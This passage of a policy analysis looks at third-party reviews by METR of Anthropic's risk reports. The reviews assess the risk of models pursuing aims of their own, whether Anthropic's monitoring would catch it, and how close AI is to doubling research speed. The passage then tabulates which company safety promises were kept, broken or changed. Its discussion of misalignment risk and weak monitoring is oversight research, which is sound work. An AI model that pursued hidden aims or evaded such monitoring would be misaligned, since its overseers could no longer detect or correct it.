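In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that models might pursue aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the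 public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve, even if Anthropic keeps every promise it has made.

METR examined automated research again in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold by then.

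*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in the public and private versions of its report about how close AI had come to doubling the pace of its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the company was to doubling by one measure.

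What METR could see and publish changed during the autumn:

| METR publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
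| 5 November, on automated research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) did the September work under an unpaid agreement, which removes one common doubt about its independence. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

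Giving METR more access did not lead to more public evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing methods for faster research would make the race between developers worse. The public has to take METR's word for more than it did before, although METR's conclusions are more credible now that it can see more.

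Comparisons between companies are less detailed. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, had a panel of experts grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five, including xAI and Meta, got better than a D. No company got better than a D for existential safety, meaning its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. These grades predate Anthropic's revision and METR's reviews, so they are a better guide to how the companies rank than to their current policies.

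### What the kept promises have in common

| Promise | Verdict | Deadline | Can outsiders see it? | Outside checker | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for UK testers (spoken, 2023) | Kept late by OpenAI and Anthropic | None | Partly | UK AISI | Moderate |
| Seoul safety policy | Kept by most large developers; late at xAI | February 2025 | Yes | METR and campaign groups, informally | Low |
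| OpenAI's computing pledge | Broken | July 2027 | No | None | High |
| Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kept late | None | Yes | Campaign groups, informally | Low |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Changed | None, only a trigger | Partly | None with power to enforce it | High |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Kept so far | Every three to six months | Yes | METR | Low |
| Anthropic's training delay | Too early to tell | January 2027 | Only if Anthropic discloses it | Possibly METR | Probably low |

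Competitive disadvantage best distinguishes the promises companies kept from those they didn't. OpenAI broke one of the two promises that would have disadvantaged a company most, and Anthropic changed the other. Companies eventually kept all the promises that have fallen due and carried little disadvantage. The early complaints about British testing fit this pattern, because companies objected to delays and leaks.

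Deadlines help in a more limited way, by making lateness easy to prove. xAI still missed its deadline, but a small watchdog group could show that it was late, to the day. Nobody could show the same for Google, because the Seoul commitments set no date for model reports. Outsiders also notice a broken promise sooner when the result is supposed to be public. Journalists noticed the missing model card within days, but the public learned only after ten months, through several unhappy employees, that OpenAI had not kept its promise on computing power.

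The effect of outside checkers is harder to judge. METR and the government institutes have produced much of the best evidence, but they cannot make a company do anything and depend on it for access. Anthropic, for example, could end its arrangement with METR if the findings became too awkward.

The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from seven well-known promises, several of them made by Anthropic. The features also tend to occur together. Companies readily set a date for something easy, such as publishing a document, but avoid setting one for something hard, such as a pause. Adding a date and a checker to a promise that is hard to keep would therefore make a breach easier to see, but might not prevent it. If OpenAI had agreed to publish the superalignment team's computing use every quarter and have an auditor confirm it, the shortfall would have been public by the end of 2023,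 while the team still existed and its leaders could have used the figures to argue for more computing power.
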